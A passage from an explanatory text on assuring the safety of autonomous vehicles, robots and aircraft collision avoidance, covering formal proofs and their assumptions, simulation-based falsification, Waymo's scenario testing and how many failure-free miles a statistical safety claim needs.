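The assumption that the intruder flies straight is hard to defend, because its pilot is probably trying to avoid a collision too. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew received conflicting instructions from air traffic control and from TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game between two players. After each piece of advice, the pilot receiving it chooses an acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do. The intruder then chooses its own vertical acceleration, up to a fixed limit. In one version it can also turn, which changes the closing speed.

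In the game version, the theorem states that the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning that some manoeuvre always avoids a near collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. The pilot has to find that manoeuvre, whereas in the earlier version every way of complying with safe advice avoids a near collision. The limits are still necessary because no strategy would guarantee an escape if the intruder could outmanoeuvre the pilot's aircraft.

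According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), an earlier ACAS X proof required hundreds of hours of human interaction with KeYmaera X. The paper's method automatically generates an explicit description of the safe region from the aircraft's trajectory.

### A safe following distance and its parameters

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, applied similar reasoning to road traffic. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision and allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car boxed in by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive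 Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable rules, with a mathematical theorem that following them prevents collisions.

The best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can and that the rear car reacts as badly as the model allows. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.5 seconds before it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s².

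During the response time, the rear car travels 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second. It then needs another 31² / (2 × 4) = 120.1 metres to brake, for a total of 135.4 metres. The front car stops in 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 metres. The rear car is never slower than the front car, so the gap shrinks until the rear car stops. The initial gap must therefore be at least 135.4 − 56.25 = 79.1 metres.

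*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the general formula. With *v* for the rear car's speed, *u* for the front car's speed, *ρ* for the response time, *a* for the rear car's acceleration during that time, and *b* and *B* for the braking of the rear and front cars, it is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

The derivation is valid for any values, but the result protects people only if the values are right. Suppose the tyres are worn and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². It now needs a gap of 119.2 metres. If it follows at 79.1 metres, as the original calculation permits, it hits the stationary front car at 15.5 metres per second, or about 56 km/h. There is no mistake in the algebra, and a theorem prover would accept every line of it. Other parameters matter too:

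| Change from the original example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 90.4 m |
| A 6% downhill slope reduces both cars' braking by 0.6 m/s² | 95.8 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 102.8 m |
| The rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 119.2 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s², the response takes 1 second and the rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 156.7 m |

The downhill slope is one condition that the model leaves out altogether. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in verifying and testing RSS, explains that the model measures a car's position along its lane and does not represent the geometry of the road. The formula can still be used on a hill if someone notices the hill and reduces the braking values.

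Assuming the worst for every parameter would make the following gap impractical in busy traffic. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 156.7 metres is more than five seconds of driving, and other cars would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected such overly defensive driving to confuse human drivers and block traffic, and they proposed that industry and regulators settle the parameter values through discussion. Discussion is a reasonable way to settle questions of policy, such as how hard a driver should expect the car in front to brake, but the assurance case needs measurements to establish how well a particular car brakes on a wet road.

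Under RSS, responsibility for a collision can fall on whoever failed to respond properly, so a car could be in many collisions without being responsible for any. An RSS proof alone would therefore not establish Waymo's top claim, the absence of unreasonable risk, which helps to explain why Waymo's release criteria include predicted collision rates.

The theorem about driving decisions also assumes that the car knows where the other vehicles are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. But two sensors are not independent if they sit behind the same wet window, as the robot's camera and laser scanner did.

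### The claims a case must add to a proof

A proof directly supports only a claim about a model. *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots* (Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi, 2019) makes this explicit in a template whose top claim is safety relative to a stated model. The assurance case needs several other claims to support a conclusion about the real machine.

One assumption behind such a proof is that the model fits the machine. For the proof about following distance, engineers would have to show that the car can brake at 4 m/s² with worn tyres, hot brakes and a full load, on every surface in its operational design domain. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that a model may leave out an essential detail and that such omissions are hard to identify in advance. They suggest starting with a simple model and making it more precise in steps, while proving that each new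 model preserves the guarantees of the previous one. This makes an omission easier to correct once someone has noticed it.

The specification also has to be right, and for the Boeing 737 MAX it was not. According to SRI, Boeing originally designed the function involved in the two crashes to act only when both the angle at which air met the wing and the g-force were high. It later removed the g-force condition so that the function could act in gentler manoeuvres, which left the function dependent on a single sensor. An attempt to prove that the software met the revised requirement would probably have succeeded.

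A specification can also be so weak that proving it establishes nothing useful. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a model of a robot that can never move will satisfy "the robot never hits anyone". Gleirscher and colleagues guard against this by requiring proof that the model has a possible starting state and can always take another step. They also add guarantees that the robot eventually does something useful. The ACAS X model avoids getting stuck because the system can always keep its current advice.

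The case must also justify trust in the tools, because a bug in a theorem prover could let it accept a false theorem. KeYmaera X limits this risk by checking every proof step with a small core program, which leaves engineers less code to trust. The ACAS X proofs also used Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, for some of the arithmetic, so they depend on those calculations being correct. Aviation authorities can give certification credit for formal methods, but they expect applicants to justify that the method is sound.

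Finally, the verified version must be the one in use. Jeannin and colleagues compared their theorem with version 13 of the ACAS X tables. Their safe regions also apply to later versions, but each new table needs a new comparison. Prebet and Platzer describe how a proof can carry over when engineers change a design. If the new system can do only what the old one could, anything that was always true of the old system is also always true of the new one. However, small edits can have unexpected effects. For example, a line that checks that an otherwise unused variable is 0 and then sets it to 1 will, inside a loop, stop the program on the second pass.

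### Checking assumptions while the machine runs

A developer cannot guarantee some assumptions before release, and may instead check them with a runtime monitor, like the one that reported wet pavement to the delivery robot. Rashid, Siddique and Tahar (2020), in *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving*, cite VeriPhy, a tool chain that turns a verified model into an executable controller with verified monitors.

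A monitor helps only if it detects the problem early enough. Suppose the rear car follows at 79.1 metres and measures its deceleration whenever it brakes. If the front car makes an emergency stop and the monitor correctly reports braking of 3 m/s² instead of 4, no fallback can prevent the collision, because the gap was already too short. A useful monitor would have to estimate the available grip before an emergency, perhaps from rain, temperature and small amounts of wheel slip, and increase the gap in time. The assurance case would then need evidence that these signs predict braking performance and that the car has time to drop back.

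Monitors can also check a learned component. SRI suggests pairing a car's main lane detector with a more cautious one, which makes weaker claims about where the lane is but requires more certainty. The car would plan with the main detector and check the plan against the cautious one. SRI describes the whole approach as highly speculative. It also proposes components that have different algorithms and training data but share the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could mislead them all.

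### What proofs about neural networks can cover

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can prove theorems about it. A typical theorem is that for every input in a given set, the output stays within given limits. For example, a tiny network might set a robot's speed from a distance reading *x*. It has two internal units, *p* = max(0, *x* − 3) and *q* = max(0, *x* − 5), and its output is *p* − *q*. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5 when *x* is between 4 and 6.

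A quick method tracks the range of each unit separately. Here *p* lies between 1 and 3 and *q* between 0 and 1, so the method can only show that the output is at most 3, and the proof fails. This bound is too high because *p* can't be 3 while *q* is 0. An exact method splits the problem at *x* = 5, where *q* starts to change. Up to 5, *q* is 0 and *p* is at most 2. Above 5, the output is (*x* − 3) − (*x* − 5), which is always 2, so the output never exceeds 2 and the claim is true. But each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could in the worst case need 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools avoid most of that work by combining rough ranges with selective splitting.

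Such proofs are most useful when the inputs are few and physically meaningful, like distance and speed, because engineers can then specify which outputs would be wrong. Engineers have no such specification for camera images. They can still prove pointwise robustness, but Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that this would add much confidence. A claim about the whole machine also needs a model of how the world produces the images, as researchers found when they applied model checking to an aircraft that taxis by camera.

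### Generating evidence automatically for robot software

Much of the software around a learned component is ordinary control logic, such as rules for when to start, stop or return to a charger. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automates most of the work of verifying this logic and recording the results. The method uses RoboChart, a notation in which engineers draw a robot's software as states and transitions. Each drawing has an exact mathematical meaning that verification tools can analyse.

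An engineer writes each requirement by filling in a template in restricted English, and a generator turns the requirement into a formal statement. The software then passes the statement to a suitable tool, which may be FDR for sequences of events and their timing, PRISM for probabilities, or the theorem prover Isabelle. The results go into the assurance case as evidence for the corresponding claim.

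FDR and PRISM are model checkers, which explore the possible states of a model instead of deriving a theorem about it. Model checking needs less human guidance, but Rashid and colleagues point out that the number of states can grow too large. Model checking also usually requires engineers to divide continuous motion into discrete steps, which loses accuracy. The lost accuracy matters less for control logic than for an aircraft's flight path.

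Yan and colleagues applied the method to a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a battery-powered mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire. The screw-removing robot changes its behaviour when it encounters new types of screw. If the software model changes but the requirements don't, the tools can repeat the checks and update the case automatically. This only partly addresses Wagner and Carlan's worry about outdated arguments, because if a robot's brakes wear out and nobody changes the RoboChart model, the tools will keep producing the same valid proof about brakes in good condition.

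### Software proofs are getting cheaper

Until recently, few developers proved anything about their software, mainly because of the cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core that took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

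The proofs concern small test programs that pass an input to a library. Developers normally run these programs on huge numbers of random inputs and look for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 of these programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for every such input, including those no tester would have tried.

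These proofs are about compiled code, so unlike proofs about source code, they also don't depend on the compiler translating the program correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, the most common type in ordinary computers. The security companies Zellic and V12 produced it by combining AI models with expert guidance. For an assurance case, such work narrows the gap between the verified version of a program and the deployed one, provided that the processor behaves as its model does.

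A proof checker can confirm an AI-written proof without anyone trusting the AI, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they need. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the technology but cautions that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the braking example supports it. A delivery robot's software could run without crashing and still order 6 km/h on wet leaves, and someone would have to test the robot on wet leaves to find out how far it slides.

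## What does a simulation trace establish, and how are informative ones found?

Developers rely on simulation to test situations that are too dangerous, rare or numerous to stage, such as a child running at a robot. For road traffic, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace of a simulation run as the position, speed and lane of every vehicle at each moment. To use a trace as evidence, engineers need a requirement precise enough for a computer to check whether the trace meets it.

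### Scoring a trace

Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "within 2 seconds" to ordinary logic. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat et al., 2023) uses it to express traffic rules. For example, a car obeys the speed limit if its speed is always at most the limit for its lane at its current position.

A computer can also calculate how close a trace came to breaking the requirement. Suppose a car in slow traffic must satisfy "the gap to the car in front always exceeds 2 m", and the trace contains gaps of 9, 5, 2.6 and 4 m at one-second intervals. These exceed 2 m by 7, 3, 0.6 and 2 m. The margin is the smallest of these values, 0.6 m, because the requirement must hold at every point in the trace. A negative margin would mean the car broke the requirement.

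"Eventually" takes the largest value instead of the smallest, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. These rules can score more complicated requirements, such as "whenever the gap is below 3 m, it exceeds 3.5 m within one second". This means that at every moment the gap must either be at least 3 m or exceed 3.5 m within the next second. At the third sample, the gap is 0.4 m too small for the first option, but a second later it exceeds 3.5 m by 0.5 m, so the score is 0.5 m. The other samples score higher, so the margin of the whole trace is also 0.5 m.

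Researchers call this number the "robustness" of the trace. It is a narrower property than the robustness of a system, because a large margin in one trace does not show how the system behaves under other conditions.

The margin can be misleading in two ways. If a requirement combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with road speed, the difference in scale can let one margin hide the other. A violation may also occur between samples. If the gap in the example can change by up to 3 metres per second, it could have fallen from 2.6 m to 1.8 m and recovered to 4 m before the next sample. With ten samples per second, the gap could fall at most 0.15 m below the lower of two neighbouring samples, so a margin of 0.6 m would rule out a violation.

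### What passing and failing traces support

One valid failing trace refutes a claim about all runs. If the claim is that the gap always exceeds 2 m in rain, a single run in rain with a gap of 1.9 m shows the claim is false for the simulated car. A passing trace supports the claim only for the conditions in that run.

Engineers still have to check that a failing trace is valid. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition in which tools search for failures and an independent program checks the failures they report. The program could not confirm some failures from one tool, which ignores what happens between samples. It also rejected some genuine failures because a throttle angle just below the permitted limit of 61.2 degrees became exactly 61.2 when the participants exported it.

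The requirement must also be reasonable. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America point out that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement when another driver may be hostile, and that engineers must specify the exceptions. A trace in which someone deliberately rams a stationary car violates "never crash" but reveals no fault in the car.

Passing traces can never cover every combination of conditions. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite a calculation that gave 10³¹ possible test cases for a set of scenarios. A method for reducing the number still left 120 million. They advise caution with such figures, which depend on many assumptions.

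Developers can instead group situations into classes and count how many classes their tests include. Schallau and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no features: whether the car turns left, whether there is oncoming traffic, and whether a pedestrian is crossing. These define 2³ = 8 classes, so a single recorded left turn covers 12.5% of them. Full coverage would still leave most speeds and distances within each class untested, and how many passing runs are enough is a statistical question.

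### Replay, closed loops and test benches

In open-loop replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to new software and examine its output, which has no effect on the recording. This works well for checking whether a detector finds the pedestrians in old footage, but less well for testing driving decisions. Suppose the recorded car braked late for a cyclist and the new software orders braking one second earlier. The car in the recording still brakes late, so the software then receives images from places where the car would not have been if it had braked earlier.

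In closed-loop simulation, the simulator moves the car according to the software's commands, computes what the sensors would then detect, and sends that back to the software. A small steering error can therefore grow, as it would on the road. The simulator must also control the other road users. If the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements and the software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the vehicle behind may hit the car.

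Simulations also differ in how much of the equipment is real. On a software-in-the-loop test bench, only the driving software is real. A hardware-in-the-loop bench adds real components, such as the car's computer. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle drives on an empty track among virtual traffic. In an ordinary test drive, everything is real. Some tests use physical stand-ins, such as a car-shaped balloon, which may look different to a sensor than a real car does.

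Steimle and colleagues argue that these labels are too coarse for choosing a test. A software-in-the-loop bench may offer both a simple and a detailed model of how the vehicle moves, and the simple one may be good enough for some tests but not others. They would first exclude every set-up that is not valid enough for the purpose, then compare the rest on cost and speed.

### From a description to exact parameters

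A test case consists of a scenario and at least one criterion for judging the result. Engineers usually start with a general description of the scenario and make it more precise in stages. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish four levels, which the table illustrates with an overtaking manoeuvre. The distances come from their example, and the speeds are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional: a description in ordinary language | One car overtakes another |
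| Abstract: a formal statement of what must happen | Car A starts behind car B in the same lane, moves to the lane on the left, passes B and returns to the lane ahead of it |
| Logical: ranges for the parameters | A starts 10 to 20 m behind B and ends 5 to 10 m ahead of it; B drives at 8 to 12 metres per second |
| Concrete: exact values that a simulator can run | A starts 14 m behind B and ends 7 m ahead of it; B drives at 10 metres per second |

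RoadLogic, built by Bartocci and colleagues, automates the step from the abstract level to the concrete level. A logic solver finds a sequence of manoeuvres that fits the description, and a motion planner turns it into paths that the cars can physically follow. A monitor then checks the resulting trace against the original description and discards runs that do not match. This check matters because a run in which car A never overtakes may meet every safety requirement but provide no evidence about overtaking.

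### Searching for failures

Randomly chosen parameters can miss rare failures, so engineers often use the margin to guide the search, a method called falsification. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van as a car approaches. The margin is 4 m if the pedestrian steps out after 1 second, 1.5 m after 2 seconds, and 2.2 m after 3 seconds. All three runs pass, but the margin is smallest at 2 seconds, so times close to that are worth trying next.

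The competition that Khandait and colleagues describe shows how much the search method matters. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. One requirement was that a simulated car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random search never found a violation, while FReaK, one of the competing tools, found one in every trial, after an average of about five simulations. FReaK builds a fast approximation of the system, calculates which inputs should give the lowest margin, and tries them on the original. If they don't cause a violation, it uses the result to improve the approximation.

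Random search sometimes finds failures faster than guided search. For a requirement on engine speed, random search needed about eight simulations on average to find a violation, while one guided tool needed 221. Results also varied for a model of a pacemaker that should pace the heart between 8 and 15 times in ten seconds: some methods found a violation in all ten trials and others in none. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a system meets its requirement, unless the developer can show that the method finds failures of that kind, for example by planting some.

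The run with the lowest margin may also be too unlikely to matter. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, note that a failure is almost always possible on the road, because an oncoming car can swerve across at the last moment. They search for the most likely failure instead. Their method trains an adversary, a program that chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles. The adversary's score has three parts:

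- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not, so that near misses score better than wide ones;
- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest score. For example, a failure that needs disturbances with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.00025. One that needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.2 each has a probability of 0.008, so it is 32 times as likely. The ranking depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and these come from experts or data. If the probabilities understate how often people run out between parked cars, the search will rank the resulting failures too low.

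Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported the most likely near mid-air collisions to its developers. The researchers had no access to the software's internal state, so the adversary controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the developers could replay each failure exactly. A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for cases where only one fails. The team used it to find encounters that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor, TCAS.

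Some of the same researchers applied the method to other systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the method found a predicted flight path with an arc that continued about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and concluded that future work needed more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians and a tighter definition of which events count as failures.

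### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo relied on a large fixed set of scenarios when it prepared to run driverless taxis in San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme as it stood then. The programme covered situations where another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. Waymo tested separately for failures of the car's own sensors.

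The engineers began by listing combinations of road user, manoeuvre and road layout, and removed those that could not lead to a conflict or that lay outside the operational design domain. They compared the list with official crash records. Those records contain little about the moments before a crash, so the engineers also used video and sensor data from human drivers' crashes and near-crashes. Many scenarios came from Waymo's existing service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Recordings from the new areas helped to identify missing scenarios. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were about 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone suddenly breaks away from a crowd. They also added one in which a pedestrian jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

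Waymo staged most of the scenarios on a closed track, using mannequins or drivers who kept a safe distance, and recorded them with the car's sensors. Engineers could then change the positions and speeds of the other road users to make the conflict more urgent. For scenarios that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generated the sensor data artificially. Every scenario then ran in software-in-the-loop simulation. Because the simulator did not run in real time, it gave each part of the software a delay equal to the 95th percentile of its running time on real cars.

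The benchmark was a model of a human driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). Waymo based the model's response time on data from human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. For each scenario, Waymo simulated braking, swerving left and swerving right, and kept the best result. No real driver is always attentive or always picks the best manoeuvre. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when responding to someone else's mistake.

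Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions than NIEON and no more events with a risk of serious injury. It had to meet the same test for vehicles overall, and for pedestrians and cyclists overall, where Waymo gave NIEON a faster response to make the test stricter. Comparing totals allows some trade-offs within a group. If NIEON collided in 30 of 400 scenarios, the software could pass the collision test with 25 collisions, even if NIEON avoided ten of those 25.

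Scenarios in which NIEON always or never collides add little to this comparison. The engineers therefore varied NIEON's response time and checked whether its collision rate changed significantly within each group. They added scenarios to the groups where it did not.

The final set contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software met the criterion in every group. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the collision counts, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed. Rare scenarios count as much as common ones, so the result is not a crash rate. The collision count also excludes impacts from behind when the car stops suddenly, and the programme did not estimate the risk that evasive action would lead to further conflicts with vehicles not involved in the original conflict.

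The best evidence about coverage came from test drives with a human behind the wheel. When the driver took over, Waymo simulated what the software would have done otherwise. It reviewed 419 of the resulting simulated collisions in which the car was responding to another road user, and found that 106 (25%) were of a kind not in the scenario set. Almost half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the set already covered most conflicts, and they added scenarios for the rest. But 25% is a large gap for a set that engineers had built systematically from several sources. They also describe the process as converging on a representative set, but a single review cannot establish that. It would take a fresh sample of conflicts to show whether the share of unfamiliar ones was falling.

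Kusano and colleagues chose a fixed set of scenarios over an adaptive search partly because it lets Waymo compare one software release with the next. They leave the search for unknown failures to other methods, including simulations based on earlier drives. But developers can run the same tests on individual changes before a release, so over time they may tune the software to those 13,000 scenarios. The test results would then overstate how well the software handles new ones.

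### Newer reference drivers and learned simulators

Waymo (2026) has since introduced another reference driver, ReD. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, while ReD also models how the person chooses between braking and swerving, and how a careful driver avoids getting into a conflict. The change could make the acceptance test easier to pass, because a driver who has to choose a manoeuvre will sometimes choose badly, or harder, because a driver who anticipates danger will have fewer conflicts.

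*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2025) presents the research behind ReD. The model generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and initially favours those that follow traffic rules. A measure of surprise builds up as events make the driver's current plan look worse, and the model makes a new plan when the total reaches a threshold, which produces a human-like delay. The model can compare only a limited number of plans, and its simulated driver needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals.

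Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict: a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. With the same settings, it also closely matched people's responses to a car that pulled out at an intersection. This is good evidence that the model generalises, but all three conflicts involve another vehicle, while almost half of Waymo's 2022 scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo describes ReD as fully automated and potentially suitable for thousands of scenarios, whereas the research version used traffic rules that the researchers selected for each scenario.

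Waymo's simulator has changed too. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates camera images and matching data from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can control the simulated car's movements, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words. The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would detect.

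A learned simulator is particularly useful for closed-loop tests that start from a recorded drive. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce broken images when the car leaves its original route, because no camera recorded the view from the new position. The World Model fills in the missing parts, so engineers can test what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of giving way. It can also generate situations Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded street.

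A simulated image can look realistic and still be wrong in ways that affect the software, which is a problem for an assurance case. Waymo's announcement contains many example videos but no measurements of how closely the generated sensor data match real data. For a tornado, there may be no real recording to compare. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) describes the generated worlds as training material, while Waymo also presents them as a stricter safety benchmark. If the same simulator is used for both training and testing, and it makes floodwater easier to recognise than it is on a real street, the software could learn from that error and then pass a test that contains it.

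## How many runs or kilometres does a safety claim need?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5% and no failure occurs, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, because a system with a higher rate would probably have failed by then. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of trials:

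*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. If the delivery robot's developer claims at most 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, the robot needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to support the claim.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

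The table repeats the calculation with newer death rates from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The rate for 2025 comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and the half-year rate from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026).

| Human benchmark (US) | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
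|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Deaths, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million | 12.4 years |
| Deaths, January to June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million | 13.4 years |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

The full-year rate is the better benchmark because the death rate has been lower in the first half of the year than in the second every year since at least 2014. The rate varies more by location than by season. In 2025 it ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A safety claim would need 637 million miles at the Rhode Island rate and 188 million at the New Mexico rate.

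This kind of test is hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and only a 5% chance of having none. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this with 95% confidence.

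Claims about injuries and crashes need far fewer miles, but they can't replace a claim about deaths. A car might have very few minor collisions and still have a rare fault that makes it drive at full speed into a stationary lorry.

### The older limits from aviation

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades earlier, with a much stricter target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli explain that statistics apply to software because its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. This holds even though a program does not wear out and always gives the same output for the same input and internal state. They calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing.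 With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Even if developers extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed, the testing needed can still be impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from test data for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the easily triggered bugs first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less.

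Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far a good record predicts the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for *s* hours without failing has this chance of running for another *t* hours:

*s* / (*s* + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. An observer who wants to be 95% sure can predict only another 53 failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very high confidence must come mostly from strong, well-founded beliefs held before the test.

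### What the miles have to represent

The 3/*p* formula assumes that trials are independent. If the delivery robot meets 3,000 people outside one school on one sunny afternoon, those similar encounters provide much less evidence than 3,000 in varied places and weather. The same problem arises when engineers count a runtime monitor's decisions, because a monitor may judge nearly the same scene many times in a row. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the independence of such decisions "only approximate, at best".

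Testing must also match the intended use. Thomas (2016) wrote in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that test miles count only if they cover the same conditions, in the same proportions, as the human driving used for comparison. Suppose a car never causes a death on dry roads but causes one every 10 million miles in rain. If a tenth of its driving is in rain, it causes one death per 100 million miles, about the human rate. If only a hundredth of the test miles are in rain, the car will appear ten times safer than it is.

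In December 2025, members of a mailing list for safety engineers argued about whether RAND's calculation was worth anything. Derek Jones complained that Kalra and Paddock had put numbers into a basic formula on simplistic assumptions. He also said they hadn't connected the numbers to human accident figures, which is wrong, since their death rate comes from official records. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, pointed out that the calculation assumes the car and its conditions don't change, which is normally untrue. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agreed with Koopman but defended the calculation as a best case. If a developer's mileage is too low even under ideal assumptions, the claim is certainly too optimistic. This is a good defence of 275 million miles as a minimum for someone with no other evidence. But every developer has other evidence, and Strigini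 considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence.

### Adding confidence from the design

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a method for working out how many runs or kilometres a safety claim needs. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers could justify a complete one. CBI needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the design meets its goal". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the claim.

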